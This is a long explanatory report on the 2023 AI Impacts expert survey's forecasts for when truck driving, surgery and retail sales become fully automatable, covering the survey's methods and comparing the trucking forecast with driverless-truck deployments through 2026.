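# When AI Researchers Expected Truck Drivers, Surgeons and Retail Salespeople to Be Automatable: The 2023 AI Impacts Survey and What Has Happened Since

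## What the survey asked and how answers became dates

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series of questionnaires in which AI researchers estimate when machines will reach particular abilities. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, runs it with outside collaborators. In October 2023 the survey asked, among other things, when machines would be able to do the work of a truck driver, a surgeon and a retail salesperson better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reported the results, first as a preprint (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) and then in revised form in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., October 2025). The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance of this in the 2030s for truck drivers and retail salespeople, and after 2050 for surgeons. The meaning of those dates depends on how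 the question was worded and how several hundred answers were combined into one curve for each job.

The respondents had all published in 2022 at one of six leading AI venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. The team had working email addresses for 18,459 of these researchers, offered each $50, and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. The invitations described the topic only vaguely, to reduce self-selection by people with strong opinions about AI. Grace and colleagues still found some skew when they compared random samples of respondents and non-respondents. Authors with at least 1,000 citations took part at 69% of the base rate, and industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. The choice of venues seems to have mattered little for the three jobs. The 50% dates given by authors from the two conferences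 covered in earlier surveys differed by about a fifth of a year at most from those given by authors from the four added venues.

Arguably a bigger worry is that the respondents are experts in machine learning, and few of them can know much about the cost of moving freight or the complication rates of operations. The question depends on cost and quality as much as on algorithms. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents may lack both general forecasting skill and knowledge of non-technical factors.

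To keep the survey to about 15 minutes, the team gave each person a random subset of the questions, and only 774 people gave usable answers to the final question of the block on occupations. The number for each named job should be close to that, since 90.3% of the people who saw the most frequently skipped question, about the job of AI researcher, answered it. The smaller group makes the forecasts somewhat less precise, but it should not bias them because the questions were assigned at random.

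### What counts as fully automatable

The block on occupations first defines a job as fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human ...". Respondents were told to ignore aspects of the job in which "being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted as a jury member, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption." The same words appear in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* and in the questionnaire for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), and Grace and colleagues quote them again for 2023. Changes in the forecasts between those years are therefore not due to a change in the definition.

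The definition is hard to apply to an actual job, partly because the questionnaire doesn't define "unaided". A self-driving truck might call a person in an office when it meets something odd. If that person steers, the truck is not unaided. If the person only confirms that a lane is closed, respondents could reasonably disagree. Human drivers also get help from dispatchers and mechanics, so "unaided" can hardly mean that no person is involved anywhere. The most natural reading is that no person does any part of what the driver used to do. On that reading, a truck that needs a remote helper on call fails the test, even if one helper serves fifty trucks and the savings are enormous. The driver's job also includes checking the vehicle and securing the load, so a truck that drives itself but leaves those tasks to someone at the depot has not automated the whole occupation.

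"Better" is hardest to apply to surgeons because the occupation question refers only to "human workers", without specifying their skill level. Other parts of the survey are more specific. The laundry-folding task sets the bar at the median clothing store employee, and the Putnam mathematics competition task sets it at the best human entrants. A robot that removed gallbladders with fewer complications than the average surgeon would satisfy one reading of "better" for one operation. It would still be a long way from doing the whole job, which includes deciding whether to operate and coping when the anatomy differs from the scan. A robot that a surgeon controls by hand doesn't qualify, however good the results, because the machine must be "unaided".

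The cost condition probably matters most for the retail salesperson. Surgeons are paid so much that a machine matching one could be expensive and still cost less. Shop staff earn little and switch between advising customers, finding sizes in the stockroom and tidying shelves, so it would be hard to build a machine that could do all of their work at a competitive price. Respondents also had to decide whether to count development costs. The machine must meet both conditions, so a cheap one that does the job worse than a person does not qualify. On a strict reading, a machine that is cheap because customers now do the work does not qualify either.

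The instruction to ignore intrinsic human advantages covers shoppers who want to deal with a person only because it is a person. A juror must be human no matter how well a machine might weigh evidence, and some customers may feel the same way about whoever sells them a wedding dress. But a shopper who prefers a human because the human is quicker to grasp what they want is responding to a difference in quality, which the instruction doesn't exclude. Sales figures alone couldn't separate the two motives, because both shoppers would choose the human. The instruction removes only the purely human aspects of an occupation, so the rest of the salesperson's job stays in the question.

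Under the instruction "feasibility, not adoption", respondents were meant to ignore regulators, unions, and the years a haulage firm takes to replace its fleet. Truck driving could be fully automatable even if a law kept driverless trucks off every road. Wide commercial use would therefore be strong evidence that the job had become automatable, but its absence would be only weak evidence that it had not.

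The wording also leaves unclear whether the machine must already exist. A job is defined as fully automatable when machines "can" do it, but full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which every occupation is fully automatable, is defined using machines that "could be built". The date could fall before anyone had built a prototype under the looser wording. The survey had a clearer rule for its narrower tasks, but not for occupations. A task counts as feasible once a lab with top resources could get it working within a year, whether or not any lab would want to.

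From testing the questions, Grace and colleagues thought it possible that some respondents read full automation of labor as requiring adoption, despite the explicit instruction not to. If the same people did that for truck drivers, the forecast for that job is later than it would be under the survey's definition.

### The order of the questions and the two framings

Respondents first date four jobs in a single grid: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then write in an existing occupation that they expect to be among the last to become fully automatable, and date that. In 2023 the largest group of write-in answers was computer and mathematical occupations, with 91, ahead of the sciences with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56. Respondents date full automation of labor (FAOL) after the write-in question, and Grace and colleagues suggest that working through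 particular jobs first may have shifted their FAOL answers. The write-in question comes after the grid, so it can't have influenced the dates for truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople, but respondents filling in a grid are likely to date the jobs relative to one another.

The occupation questions also lacked an instruction that most of the other respondents received. Those respondents were asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and were told to assume that scientific activity continues without major negative disruption. Someone answering the occupation questions could therefore give a later date for truck drivers because they feared a war or a ban on AI research.

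AI Impacts asked all these timing questions in two forms and randomly assigned half the respondents to each form for the whole survey. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents state in how many years the chance that truck driving is fully automatable will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years framing, they state how likely it is that truck driving will be fully automatable within 10, 20 and 50 years, which for the 2023 survey means by 2033, 2043 and 2073. Fixed-years answers are systematically later, even though both forms measure the same belief. AI Impacts does not know which form is more accurate, and it combined the two with equal weight.

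### From three answers to one year

Both forms of the question yield three pairs of a year and a probability. The team cleaned the data before using it. For example, it changed "2033" to 10 where the answer should have been a number of years. Of the 17,793 answers to all the timing questions, it removed 555 in which the probability fell over time, which is impossible because an event that has happened by one year has also happened by any later year. It also removed 568 incomplete answers. It kept answers such as "never" and recorded them as 100,000,000 years.

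The next step turns each person's three points into a continuous curve, so that fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers can go into the same average. The team used the cumulative gamma distribution, which gives the probability F(t) that the milestone has arrived by t years from now:

F(t) = 1 / (Γ(k) · θᵏ) × ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx

The curve starts at zero today and climbs towards 100%. The shape parameter k controls how abruptly it climbs, the scale parameter θ stretches it along the time axis, and the constant Γ(k) makes it level off at 100%. For each respondent, software finds the k and θ that minimize the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and the curve.

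The team then averages the curves year by year. If 700 people have curves for truck driver, the aggregate forecast for 2035 is the average of their 700 probabilities for that year. The 50% year is the year this average curve crosses 50%.

Three invented respondents are enough to see what the averaging does.

| | Chance by year 10 | Chance by year 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 80% | 90% |
| Respondent B | 50% | 60% |
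| Respondent C | 10% | 12% |
| Mean of the three | 46.7% | 54.0% |

The mean is 3.3 points below 50% in year 10 and rises 7.3 points over the next two years. A straight line between the two values crosses 50% at 10 + 2 × (3.3 / 7.3), or about year 10.9. B, the middle respondent, is at 50% in year 10. People often call the 50% year the survey's "median" date, which is a fair description of the average curve but not of the middle respondent's answer. If C gave 0% for both years, the mean would fall to 43.3% in year 10 and 50% in year 12. The 50% year would then move to year 12, even though B would still be the middle respondent, with the same answers.

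The most thorough criticism of this procedure came from Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data that AI Impacts published on its own site. His first objection is that a gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it can pass exactly through two points but in general not through three. For example, a respondent who thinks a job will probably be automated soon, but may turn out to be very hard to automate, could sensibly give 10% by year 10, 50% by year 20 and 90% by year 100. A gamma curve with k = 4.5 and θ = 4.8 matches the first two answers almost exactly, but it reaches 90% around year 35 and practically 100% by year 100, which removes the respondent's 10% chance that automation takes more than 100 years.

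Minimizing squared gaps makes this worse, because the gap between 90% and 100% is small on that measure even though the two beliefs are very different. Adamczewski found real cases of this, including a respondent who gave 90% by year 150 but whose fitted curve was at 99.98% by then. He judged the fits extremely poor for more than 15% of the data.

The gamma curves misrepresent some individuals' answers, but this makes little difference to the aggregate. It barely moved when Adamczewski refitted the data with flexible curves that pass through all three points, or when he tried several other standard families of curves and a different measure of error. He says he does not fully understand why, though most of the individual gamma fits were acceptable.

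Adamczewski also aggregated the answers by taking the median probability for each year instead of the mean. For all four named jobs, the median curve starts below the mean curve and later overtakes it, because a minority with high probabilities pulls the mean up in the early years and a minority with very low ones holds it down in the later years. The effect is strongest for FAOL, where the mean curve reaches 50% around 2110 in his calculation but does not reach 80% until 2843. He prefers the median but has very low confidence that it is an improvement, and there seems to be no decisive argument either way. Extreme answers move the mean in proportion to their distance from the rest, which is an advantage if the people who gave them know something the others don't.

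### What a 50% year commits the forecasters to

A 50% year of 2035 would mean that respondents, on average, gave a 50% chance that the job would be fully automatable by 2035 and a 50% chance that this would happen later or never. The forecast would not be wrong if the job became fully automatable in 2030, or if drivers still outperformed machines in 2040. Because the year is only one point on a wide curve, the published charts also show the range from the 25% year to the 75% year. That range reflects respondents' uncertainty and disagreement, not sampling error, which would give a much narrower range.

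The average would also be 50% whether every respondent answered 50%, or half were certain of success and half were certain of failure. The answers for retail salesperson lie somewhere between these cases. Among those whom AI Impacts asked about 2043, the middle half gave chances from 30% to 90%. No single outcome can refute the average of such varied views, though it can count against the forecasts at either extreme. Adamczewski recommends against reducing the survey to a 50% year at all, and would rather quote two points on the curve, such as the 20% and 80% years.

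An outcome can still be partial evidence for or against a forecast. If a job became automatable by a date for which the aggregate forecast gave a 5% chance and a rival forecast gave 40%, the evidence would favor the rival by eight to one. Checking many milestones would also help, since about half should arrive before their 50% years if the forecasts are well calibrated. But the same advances in AI drive many of the milestones, so they are likely to come early or late together, and forty of them provide much less evidence than forty independent tests would. Three jobs provide even less, and someone must first decide whether each job is fully automatable yet, using a definition with the weaknesses described above.

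## The forecast years and how they moved from 2016 to 2023

AI researchers gave later dates for all three jobs in 2023 than in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the results of the first survey, in which researchers gave a 50% chance that truck drivers would be automatable by 2027, retail salespeople by 2031 and surgeons by 2053. In the 2023 survey, the date for truck drivers was about 2035. The date for retail salespeople had moved less and was now slightly earlier than the one for truck drivers.

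The journal article by Grace and colleagues compares the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. It plots the job dates for 2022 and 2023 as points on charts without giving the numbers, so many of the job entries in this table are estimates or limits based on the order of the points and remarks in the text.

| 50% year | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail salesperson | 2031 | later than in 2023 | between 2031 and 2035 |
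| Truck driver | 2027 | 2035 or slightly later | about 2035 |
| Surgeon | 2053 | up to 13 years later than in 2023 | after 2053 |
| AI researcher | 2096 to 2140, depending on region | 13 to 48 years later than in 2023 | after surgeon, before 2116 |
| Every task (HLMI) | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation (FAOL) | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The truck driver estimate for 2023 is the firmest of these. In a chart that lists the milestones from earliest to latest, truck driver falls between working out the physical laws of a virtual world and replicating a machine learning paper. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues give 12 years for both tasks, which puts truck driver at about 2035. Retail salesperson comes just before these two tasks and after all 33 tasks forecast within ten years. Its date must also be later than 2031, the 2016 estimate, because Grace and colleagues write that it had moved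 later since then. The surgeon date is later than the date for solving a famous open problem in mathematics, which respondents put 27 years away.

For each job, the same chart has a bar running from the 25% year to the 75% year, again without numbers. Readers can compute exact values for 2023 with the code and data in Adamczewski's GitHub repository, *tadamcz/espai*.

Little can be concluded from retail overtaking trucking. The two dates are at most four years apart, and in 2016 the order already depended on where respondents had been undergraduates. Those who had studied in Asia put retail 10.0 years away and trucking 10.2, while those who had studied in North America put retail 20.2 years away and trucking 10.6. These regional figures are rough, since only 97 people answered the FAOL question at the end of the same block that year.

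### What moved between 2022 and 2023

The forecasts for all four named jobs moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, but by very different amounts. Grace and colleagues rank the milestones by how far their forecasts moved. AI researcher is second, after FAOL, and truck driver is near the bottom.

Grace and colleagues applied Yuen's test to each milestone to see which shifts were larger than chance would produce. The test compares trimmed means, which are averages taken after dropping a fixed share of the highest and lowest answers. Without trimming, a single answer of "never" would dominate the average. They ran the test only on the fixed-probabilities framing.

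| | Fall in the trimmed mean, in years | Confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail salesperson | 3.5 | 1.0 to 5.9 | 0.006 |
| Truck driver | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.4 | 0.91 |
| Surgeon | 5.9 | 0.3 to 11.6 | 0.041 |
| AI researcher | 21.8 | 8.6 to 35.1 | 0.007 |

For trucking, the interval makes a shift of more than about three years in either direction unlikely. The minus sign means that the trimmed mean was slightly higher in 2023, whereas the aggregate forecast moved slightly earlier. Two changes this close to zero can easily have opposite signs, because the aggregate includes the people who answered in the fixed-years framing and keeps the extreme answers that the test drops.

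The evidence for retail and surgery is weaker than the p-values suggest. Grace and colleagues tested 39 milestones, so about two would fall below 0.05 by chance even if nothing had changed. Thirteen did, all towards earlier dates, so most of the movement is surely real. But a p-value of 0.041 for one milestone out of 39 is weak evidence that the forecast for that milestone changed.

The passage of time may also account for part of the shift. Respondents give a number of years from the day they answer, so a person who expected 2035 all along would say 13 in 2022 and 12 in 2023. Grace and colleagues describe the test for HLMI as a comparison of the "predicted time until" a 50% chance. If they did not convert the answers to calendar years, about 1.2 years of each fall comes from the fourteen months between the surveys. Retail would then have moved about 2.3 years earlier and surgery 4.7, and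 both confidence intervals would include zero. Trucking would have moved about 1.3 years later, and only the AI researcher result would still be clear.

The fixed-years answers give some independent support for the retail shift. HolonIQ's *How likely are different occupations to be fully automated* (2023), a chart based on the 2022 survey, gives 50-year figures of 90% for truck drivers, 80% for retail salespeople and about half for surgeons. HolonIQ loosely describes these as amounts of automation, but respondents gave probabilities. In 2023 the median answer for retail within 50 years was 90%, according to Adamczewski. If the HolonIQ figures are medians too, the median for retail rose ten percentage points in a little over a year.

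The four venues added in 2023 can't explain any of these changes, because researchers who published there gave nearly the same dates for the three jobs as the other respondents. Even for the job of AI researcher, the difference was only 0.41 years.

ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and probably explains the large shift in the forecast for AI researchers, but respondents did not become more optimistic only about work done with words and code. Some forecasts for physical work barely moved, including those for folding laundry and assembling LEGO, and there was no large shift for truck drivers. But the forecast for surgery seems to have moved at least a little, and the date for a two-legged robot to beat the fastest runners over 5 kilometers came 3.5 years closer (p = 0.036). The forecast for translating text about as well as a fluent amateur did not change significantly.

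### Why the dates are later than in 2016

In 2016, AI researchers expected truck driving to be automatable in 11 years. The 2023 forecast was about 12 years, so the expected wait had not shortened even though seven years had passed. The wait for retail sales fell from 15 years to somewhere between 8 and 12, a drop of less than seven years. For surgery, the wait was 37 years in the 2016 forecast and more than 30 in the 2023 one.

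The three jobs were not unusual in this. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compare with 2016, 15 had moved later. The more distant milestones went the other way, with HLMI, FAOL and AI researcher all earlier in 2023 than in 2016. The same split appears within the forecasts for HLMI and FAOL:

- The 10% year for HLMI went from 2025 to 2027 between 2016 and 2023, while its 50% year went from 2061 to 2047.
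- The 10% year for FAOL went from 2036 to 2037, while its 50% year went from 2138 to 2116.

Respondents became a little more cautious about near-term milestones and more optimistic about those they had thought were distant. One plausible reason is that near-term forecasts are tested sooner. By 2022, anyone forecasting when truck driving would be automatable could compare progress with the time left before 2027, whereas nothing had yet happened that could count against a forecast of 2138. Surgery fits this explanation less well, since it was a distant milestone whose forecast moved later.

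The respondents were also largely different people. In 2016 the team contacted 1,634 authors from two conferences. In 2022 AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 authors from the same two conferences after setting aside half of the pool for another survey, so the full pool had grown roughly fivefold. The newcomers may have held different views. The 2023 comparison of old and new venues doesn't help with this, because it doesn't show how the group of authors at the original two had changed. AI Impacts also contacted the earlier participants again in 2022 to compare the same people's answers over time, which is a much better way to tell whether anyone changed their mind.

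Grace and colleagues did not report a significance test for the changes in the job forecasts since 2016. The trucking forecast moved eight years later, which is a large shift compared with the others, and I would be surprised if it were noise.

 The smaller slip for retail could more easily be chance, given how few people answered in 2016.

### How far respondents disagreed about retail

The wording of the question changed the forecast date for retail more than the seven years between the surveys did. In the fixed-years framing, respondents gave a median 50% chance that retail sales would be fully automatable by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities framing, Adamczewski found from the raw answers that 85% of respondents gave 2043 or earlier as the year when the chance would reach 50%. The combined 50% year, 2035 at the latest, is a compromise between the answers of two groups that differed only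 in which framing they received.

The gap between the two framings is just as wide for later dates. The median answer in the fixed-years group was a 90% chance by 2073, while at least 85% of the fixed-probabilities group gave a date well before 2073 for a 90% chance. The framing had the same effect on HLMI forecasts, which put a 50% chance 34 years away in the fixed-years framing and 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities framing.

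Because each survey gave the two framings equal weight, this shouldn't distort comparisons between surveys much. It matters more to anyone using the retail date itself. If the fixed-years answers are more accurate, that date should be in the early 2040s, and a shop still full of human staff in 2036 would not be surprising.

Respondents who got the same form of the question also disagreed widely. The middle 70% of fixed-years answers for 2043 ranged from a 10% to a 98% chance. For 2073, more than a quarter of respondents gave a 100% chance.

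### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

Truck driving and retail come before both of the survey's general milestones, but surgery comes after HLMI. The forecast reaches 50% for HLMI in 2047 and for surgeons only after 2053. These two forecasts are inconsistent if taken literally, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can do every task in a surgeon's job. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that the two questions went to different participants, so no respondent had to contradict themselves to produce this result.

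The gap between HLMI and FAOL is the same puzzle on a larger scale. It was 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. FAOL's dependence on the slowest occupation to automate can't explain the gap, because HLMI depends on the hardest task. Averaging doesn't explain it either, since the gap is there in the raw answers. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the median answers were 20 years for a 50% chance of HLMI and 70 years for a 50% chance of FAOL. In the other framing, the median chances within 20 years were 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

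Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the 69-year gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. Some of their suggestions concern the FAOL questions: respondents were not told to assume that science continues undisrupted, they had just considered particular jobs, and they may have been thinking of adoption rather than feasibility. Another suggestion is that people picture physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks. That would explain why surgery comes after HLMI, but not why AI researcher, mostly a desk job, comes later still. Disruption to science would have to be both likely and very long-lasting to add 69 years.

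Thinking about particular jobs looks like a better explanation. Someone who pictures an actual surgeon or researcher may remember parts of the work that they would overlook when asked about "every task", and so give a later date. If so, the dates for trucking and retail may be later than the same people would have given for a list of the tasks involved. That wouldn't necessarily make the dates less accurate, since remembering the awkward parts of a job should help.

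Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two framings of one question and pools the answers, using medians instead of means. His combined curve reaches a probability of 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. He also checked 20 articles that cite the preprint, and seven quoted a date for either milestone. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both, so most people who know the survey secondhand will have seen the earlier of its two answers.

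## Driverless trucks compared with the truck driver forecast

By December 2026, trucks in the southern United States were hauling commercial freight with nobody at the wheel, but truck driving was not yet fully automatable in the survey's sense. The trucks drive themselves on long highway routes, while people still couple the trailers, inspect the vehicles and secure the loads. Most of the evidence on safety and cost comes from the companies that sell the systems. The 2016 survey's 50% year for the job, 2027, now looks too early unless one counts only highway driving. The 2023 survey's date of about 2035 could still prove early or late.

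### From the closures of 2023 to the new trucks of 2026

The 2023 survey went out at a bad time for driverless trucking. Embark, a self-driving truck startup, had sold itself that summer after running out of options, and Waymo had shelved its trucking program to concentrate on robotaxis. TuSimple announced at the end of the year that it would close its American business. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) calls the sector in those years "a graveyard of failed startups and R&D projects". The closures may partly explain why the trucking forecast hardly changed between 2022 and 2023, while many other forecasts shifted to earlier dates.

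Pittsburgh-based Aurora kept going and began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in April 2025. Within weeks Paccar, which built the trucks, asked for a person in the driver's seat, and Aurora put an observer there. Aurora still counted the miles as driverless because the observer's job was to watch, though they weren't driverless in the stricter sense of an empty cab.

Aurora expanded the service with the observers aboard. Aurora (2025) told investors in October that it had validated night driving in July and that one truck had covered nearly 18,000 miles in a month. It had five driverless trucks at the time and had just opened a second route, the 600 miles from Fort Worth to El Paso, according to Trucking Dive (2025). Validation in rain and heavy wind took longer, and TipRanks (2025) reported that Aurora had postponed it until January 2026.

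Aurora's trucks passed 100,000 driverless miles in the autumn of 2025 and 250,000 around the time of Aurora's *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026). The total reached 370,000 in April 2026, according to Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026), and 440,000 in June, according to Paxton. Aurora says that 18,000 miles a month is about double the industry's usual pace, which implies that an ordinary truck covers roughly 110,000 miles a year. The June total is therefore about what four ordinary trucks cover in a year.

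In July 2026, a few weeks after its second-quarter target, Aurora launched a second generation of trucks meant to run without an observer. They use a vehicle made by International. Aurora (2026) describes the new fleet as running "without a person behind the wheel". That wording doesn't rule out an observer elsewhere in the cab, but the company had told shareholders in May that these trucks would not need one. Aurora (2026) reported that its network had ten driverless routes across the Sun Belt, the band of southern states from California to Florida.

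In July Aurora also expected to have 200 driverless trucks in operation by the end of the year, forty times as many as in October 2025. Roush, which fits the equipment, was aiming for an annual production rate of 1,000 trucks by then, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). Volvo, which builds trucks around the same Aurora system, planned to start running them driverless in the first quarter of 2027.

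Kodiak, Aurora's main American rival, first removed the driver in an easier environment than the highway. At the end of June 2026 it had 35 trucks working commercially with no humans aboard in the Permian Basin, an oilfield region of Texas and New Mexico, according to Kodiak AI (2026). Haberler's *Kodiak AI hisseleri yükseldi* (2026) reported 40,000 hours of paid driverless work in the second quarter. If all 35 trucks ran throughout the quarter, each averaged between twelve and thirteen hours a day, which is plausible for industrial hauling. Kodiak treats the Permian Basin as a separate environment from the highway, with its own safety case (a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system can operate safely there).

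Kodiak's highway trucks still had an observer in the cab. They were completing the run from Dallas to Houston without the observer taking control, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026). In Hays's *Kodiak ready to 'pull the driver' and launch unsupervised driverless trucks* (2026), chief executive Don Burnette said the first truck would run without an observer at the end of the year. In October, Guthrie's *Kodiak announces historic order for driverless trucks* (2026) reported an order from the haulage firm DTL Transport. The highway launch had still not happened when Fisher interviewed a Kodiak executive on December 1 for *Inside Kodiak AI’s push toward driverless long-haul freight* (2026).

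Kodiak reported that it considered 93% of the claims and evidence in its highway safety case materially complete at the end of August 2026, up from 84% in February. This figure is much more useful for judging whether the company will keep to its schedule than for judging how safe the trucks are, because it counts finished items, and the last 7% could include the hardest ones.

### What the truck does and what people still do

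Before a driverless run, people load the trailer, secure the cargo, couple the trailer to the truck and inspect both. The truck then drives itself from the terminal to the highway, which in Houston means 7 miles of ordinary streets. On the highway it keeps its lane, overtakes, merges and handles roadworks for several hours. If it encounters something it can't interpret, it can signal remote staff for advice. If it breaks down, it has to pull over and wait for a mechanic.

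At the other end, the truck leaves the highway and parks at a terminal or in the customer's yard. If it parks at a terminal, a human driver takes the trailer to its destination. Aurora is trying to eliminate this handover. It told shareholders in May 2026 that it was preparing to drive inside three customers' yards and expected most of the year's revenue to come from runs between customer facilities.

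As of spring 2026, Aurora had only recently begun testing, with a person supervising, whether its trucks could get through weigh stations and refuel at truck stops. Both abilities matter more as routes get longer, since a truck that can't refuel without help needs staff at fixed points along the way.

Besides driving, truck drivers inspect their trailers before and after a trip, secure cargo, log their hours and report mechanical problems, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US government agency that tracks employment. The log is mostly unnecessary without a driver who can get tired, and a truck's sensors can report many faults. Inspecting trailers and securing cargo are physical jobs, which depot staff do for driverless trucks.

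Aurora's customers describe a division of labor between driverless trucks and human drivers. The head of Hirschbach, a trucking company, expects driverless trucks to take the longer and less desirable routes. McLane, which supplies restaurants, wants its own drivers to concentrate on the last mile and on dealing with customers. Restaurant deliveries would be much harder to automate than highway driving because they involve unloading goods in awkward places.

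This division also means that a successful driverless trucking industry might never automate the whole job. One depot worker can couple and inspect trailers for many trucks, so companies have little reason to pay for a robot to do it. The survey asked when automating the whole job would be possible, and even that could come many years after driverless trucks are common.

### Unaided, better and cheaper

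The trucks come closest to being "unaided" on the highway. Aurora's remote staff advise the truck but do not steer it. Because they are on call, the truck is not strictly unaided. How much it relies on them depends on how often it signals for help and whether it could have stopped safely without an answer. In its May letter, Aurora reported miles, punctuality and collisions, but not how often its trucks signaled for help.

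Aurora reports no collisions attributed to its system, which is encouraging, but the record is short. If human truckers caused one collision per million miles, a round number used only for illustration, an equally safe system would have a 64% chance of driving 440,000 miles without causing any, and a system twice as dangerous would have a 41% chance. With 95% confidence, a clean record over that distance rules out only rates above about seven collisions per million miles.

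The record also looks somewhat better than it would for the whole job, because the routes are mostly highway in mild climates and, for most of the miles, a person in the driver's seat could have stepped in. The word "attributed" excludes crashes that Aurora considers someone else's fault, which is reasonable, but the company is judging its own product. A fair comparison would need human crash rates on the same roads, with the same rule for assigning blame.

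Much better evidence could come soon. Aurora says the trucks it runs for the haulage firm Werner are on track to drive more than 225,000 miles a year each. At that pace, two hundred trucks would cover 45 million miles a year and match the entire record up to June 2026 in under four days. Within a year or so, there could be enough data to tell whether the fleet causes fewer ordinary collisions than human drivers. Comparing fatal crash rates would take longer because fatal crashes are much rarer.

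Driverless trucks are already clearly better than human drivers only in endurance. Federal rules let a trucker drive for at most 11 hours before a long break. Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025) reported that Aurora was preparing to extend its El Paso route by 400 miles to Phoenix, for a total of about 1,000 miles. At 60 miles an hour that takes nearly 17 hours, so a lone human driver would have to stop and sleep. Aurora claims that all its driverless loads up to April 2026 arrived on time.

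The evidence on cost is weaker and consists mostly of targets. Aurora's executives gave two target prices in July 2026, according to *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 中财网. Aurora aims to charge at least $2 a mile when it supplies the truck, the insurance and the driving, and at least $0.85 a mile for the driving system and related services when the customer buys and manages the truck. It plans to start moving customers to the second arrangement in 2027.

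At $0.85 a mile, the subscription comes to $93,500 for 110,000 miles a year, so it would save money on driving alone only if a driver cost the firm more than that in wages and benefits. The larger saving would come from needing half as many trucks for the same freight, if each truck covers twice the distance in a year. But the firm must also pay somebody to do the coupling, inspection and local delivery that the driver used to do.

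Aurora has an interest in quoting a price that attracts customers, so its quoted price may not reflect what the service costs to run. In the first quarter of 2026, the company had $1 million in revenue and $6 million in direct costs, before any spending on research. Its operating loss was $244 million. These figures come from a tiny fleet and include loads with human supervisors aboard, so they are a poor guide to what a mature service would cost. Aurora expects its new hardware to cost half as much as the old and to last a million miles, which would lower its costs.

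A large order at the target price would be better evidence, because the buyer would be risking its own money. The closest example is Hirschbach's plan to own and operate 500 Aurora trucks, with deliveries starting in 2027. In May the two companies had only a memorandum of understanding, and Aurora expected to sign a definitive contract later in the year.

On a strict reading, truck driving does not meet the survey's test for automation in December 2026, mainly because of the work done outside the cab. But respondents had fifteen minutes for the whole questionnaire and could easily have read "truck driver" as "driving a truck". On that looser reading, a machine that drives between southern cities more safely and cheaply than a person could meet the test. Such a machine might arrive within a few years, which would make the 2016 forecast look much less mistaken.

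### Technical limits and legal ones

Survey respondents were told to ignore adoption, so the reason driverless trucks are absent from a given road matters. Technical limits at least partly explain their absence from northern roads in winter. Aurora has built its network in the Sun Belt, and in May 2026 it was still finishing software for more severe rain and for the full range of complicated roadworks. A truck that has to stop for snow cannot replace a driver in Minnesota, even if the law allows driverless trucks there.

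California law kept heavy autonomous trucks off the state's roads until new rules came into use in the summer of 2026, while Texas already allowed them. Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, reported that Aurora and Kodiak received the first test permits in August, days after the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, sued to have the rules repealed. Companies must first test in California with a driver aboard. If the union wins, the trucks will stay out of the state, but the forecast date for feasibility shouldn't change.

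Federal law poses a smaller obstacle of the same sort. When a truck stops on the shoulder of a highway, the driver has to put out warning devices, usually reflective triangles, within ten minutes. A truck with no one aboard can't do this. Flashing lights mounted on the cab might warn approaching traffic just as well, and then the only obstacle would be the wording of the rule. But if triangles placed well behind the truck prevent more crashes, a driverless truck can't do a useful part of the driver's job.

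Paccar's observer fits neither category. Texas law didn't require one, and Aurora maintained that its system didn't need one. People stayed in the cabs for over a year because Paccar, the manufacturer, was cautious, so a count of empty cabs in early 2026 would have understated the technology's progress.

### Jobs so far and jobs expected

Driverless trucks have had no visible effect on truck driver employment. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025) reports that the United States had about 1.7 million heavy truck drivers in 2012 and more than 2.2 million in 2023. If Aurora had 200 driverless trucks and each covered twice the usual distance, they would do the driving of about 400 drivers, or one in 5,500.

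Machovec and colleagues, economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, explain why the agency did not lower its projections for truck drivers in the 2010s, when many people expected autonomous vehicles to replace them. The agency judged the effects too uncertain, and unlikely in the short to medium term because regulation and public safety concerns would slow adoption. The projections were right about this.

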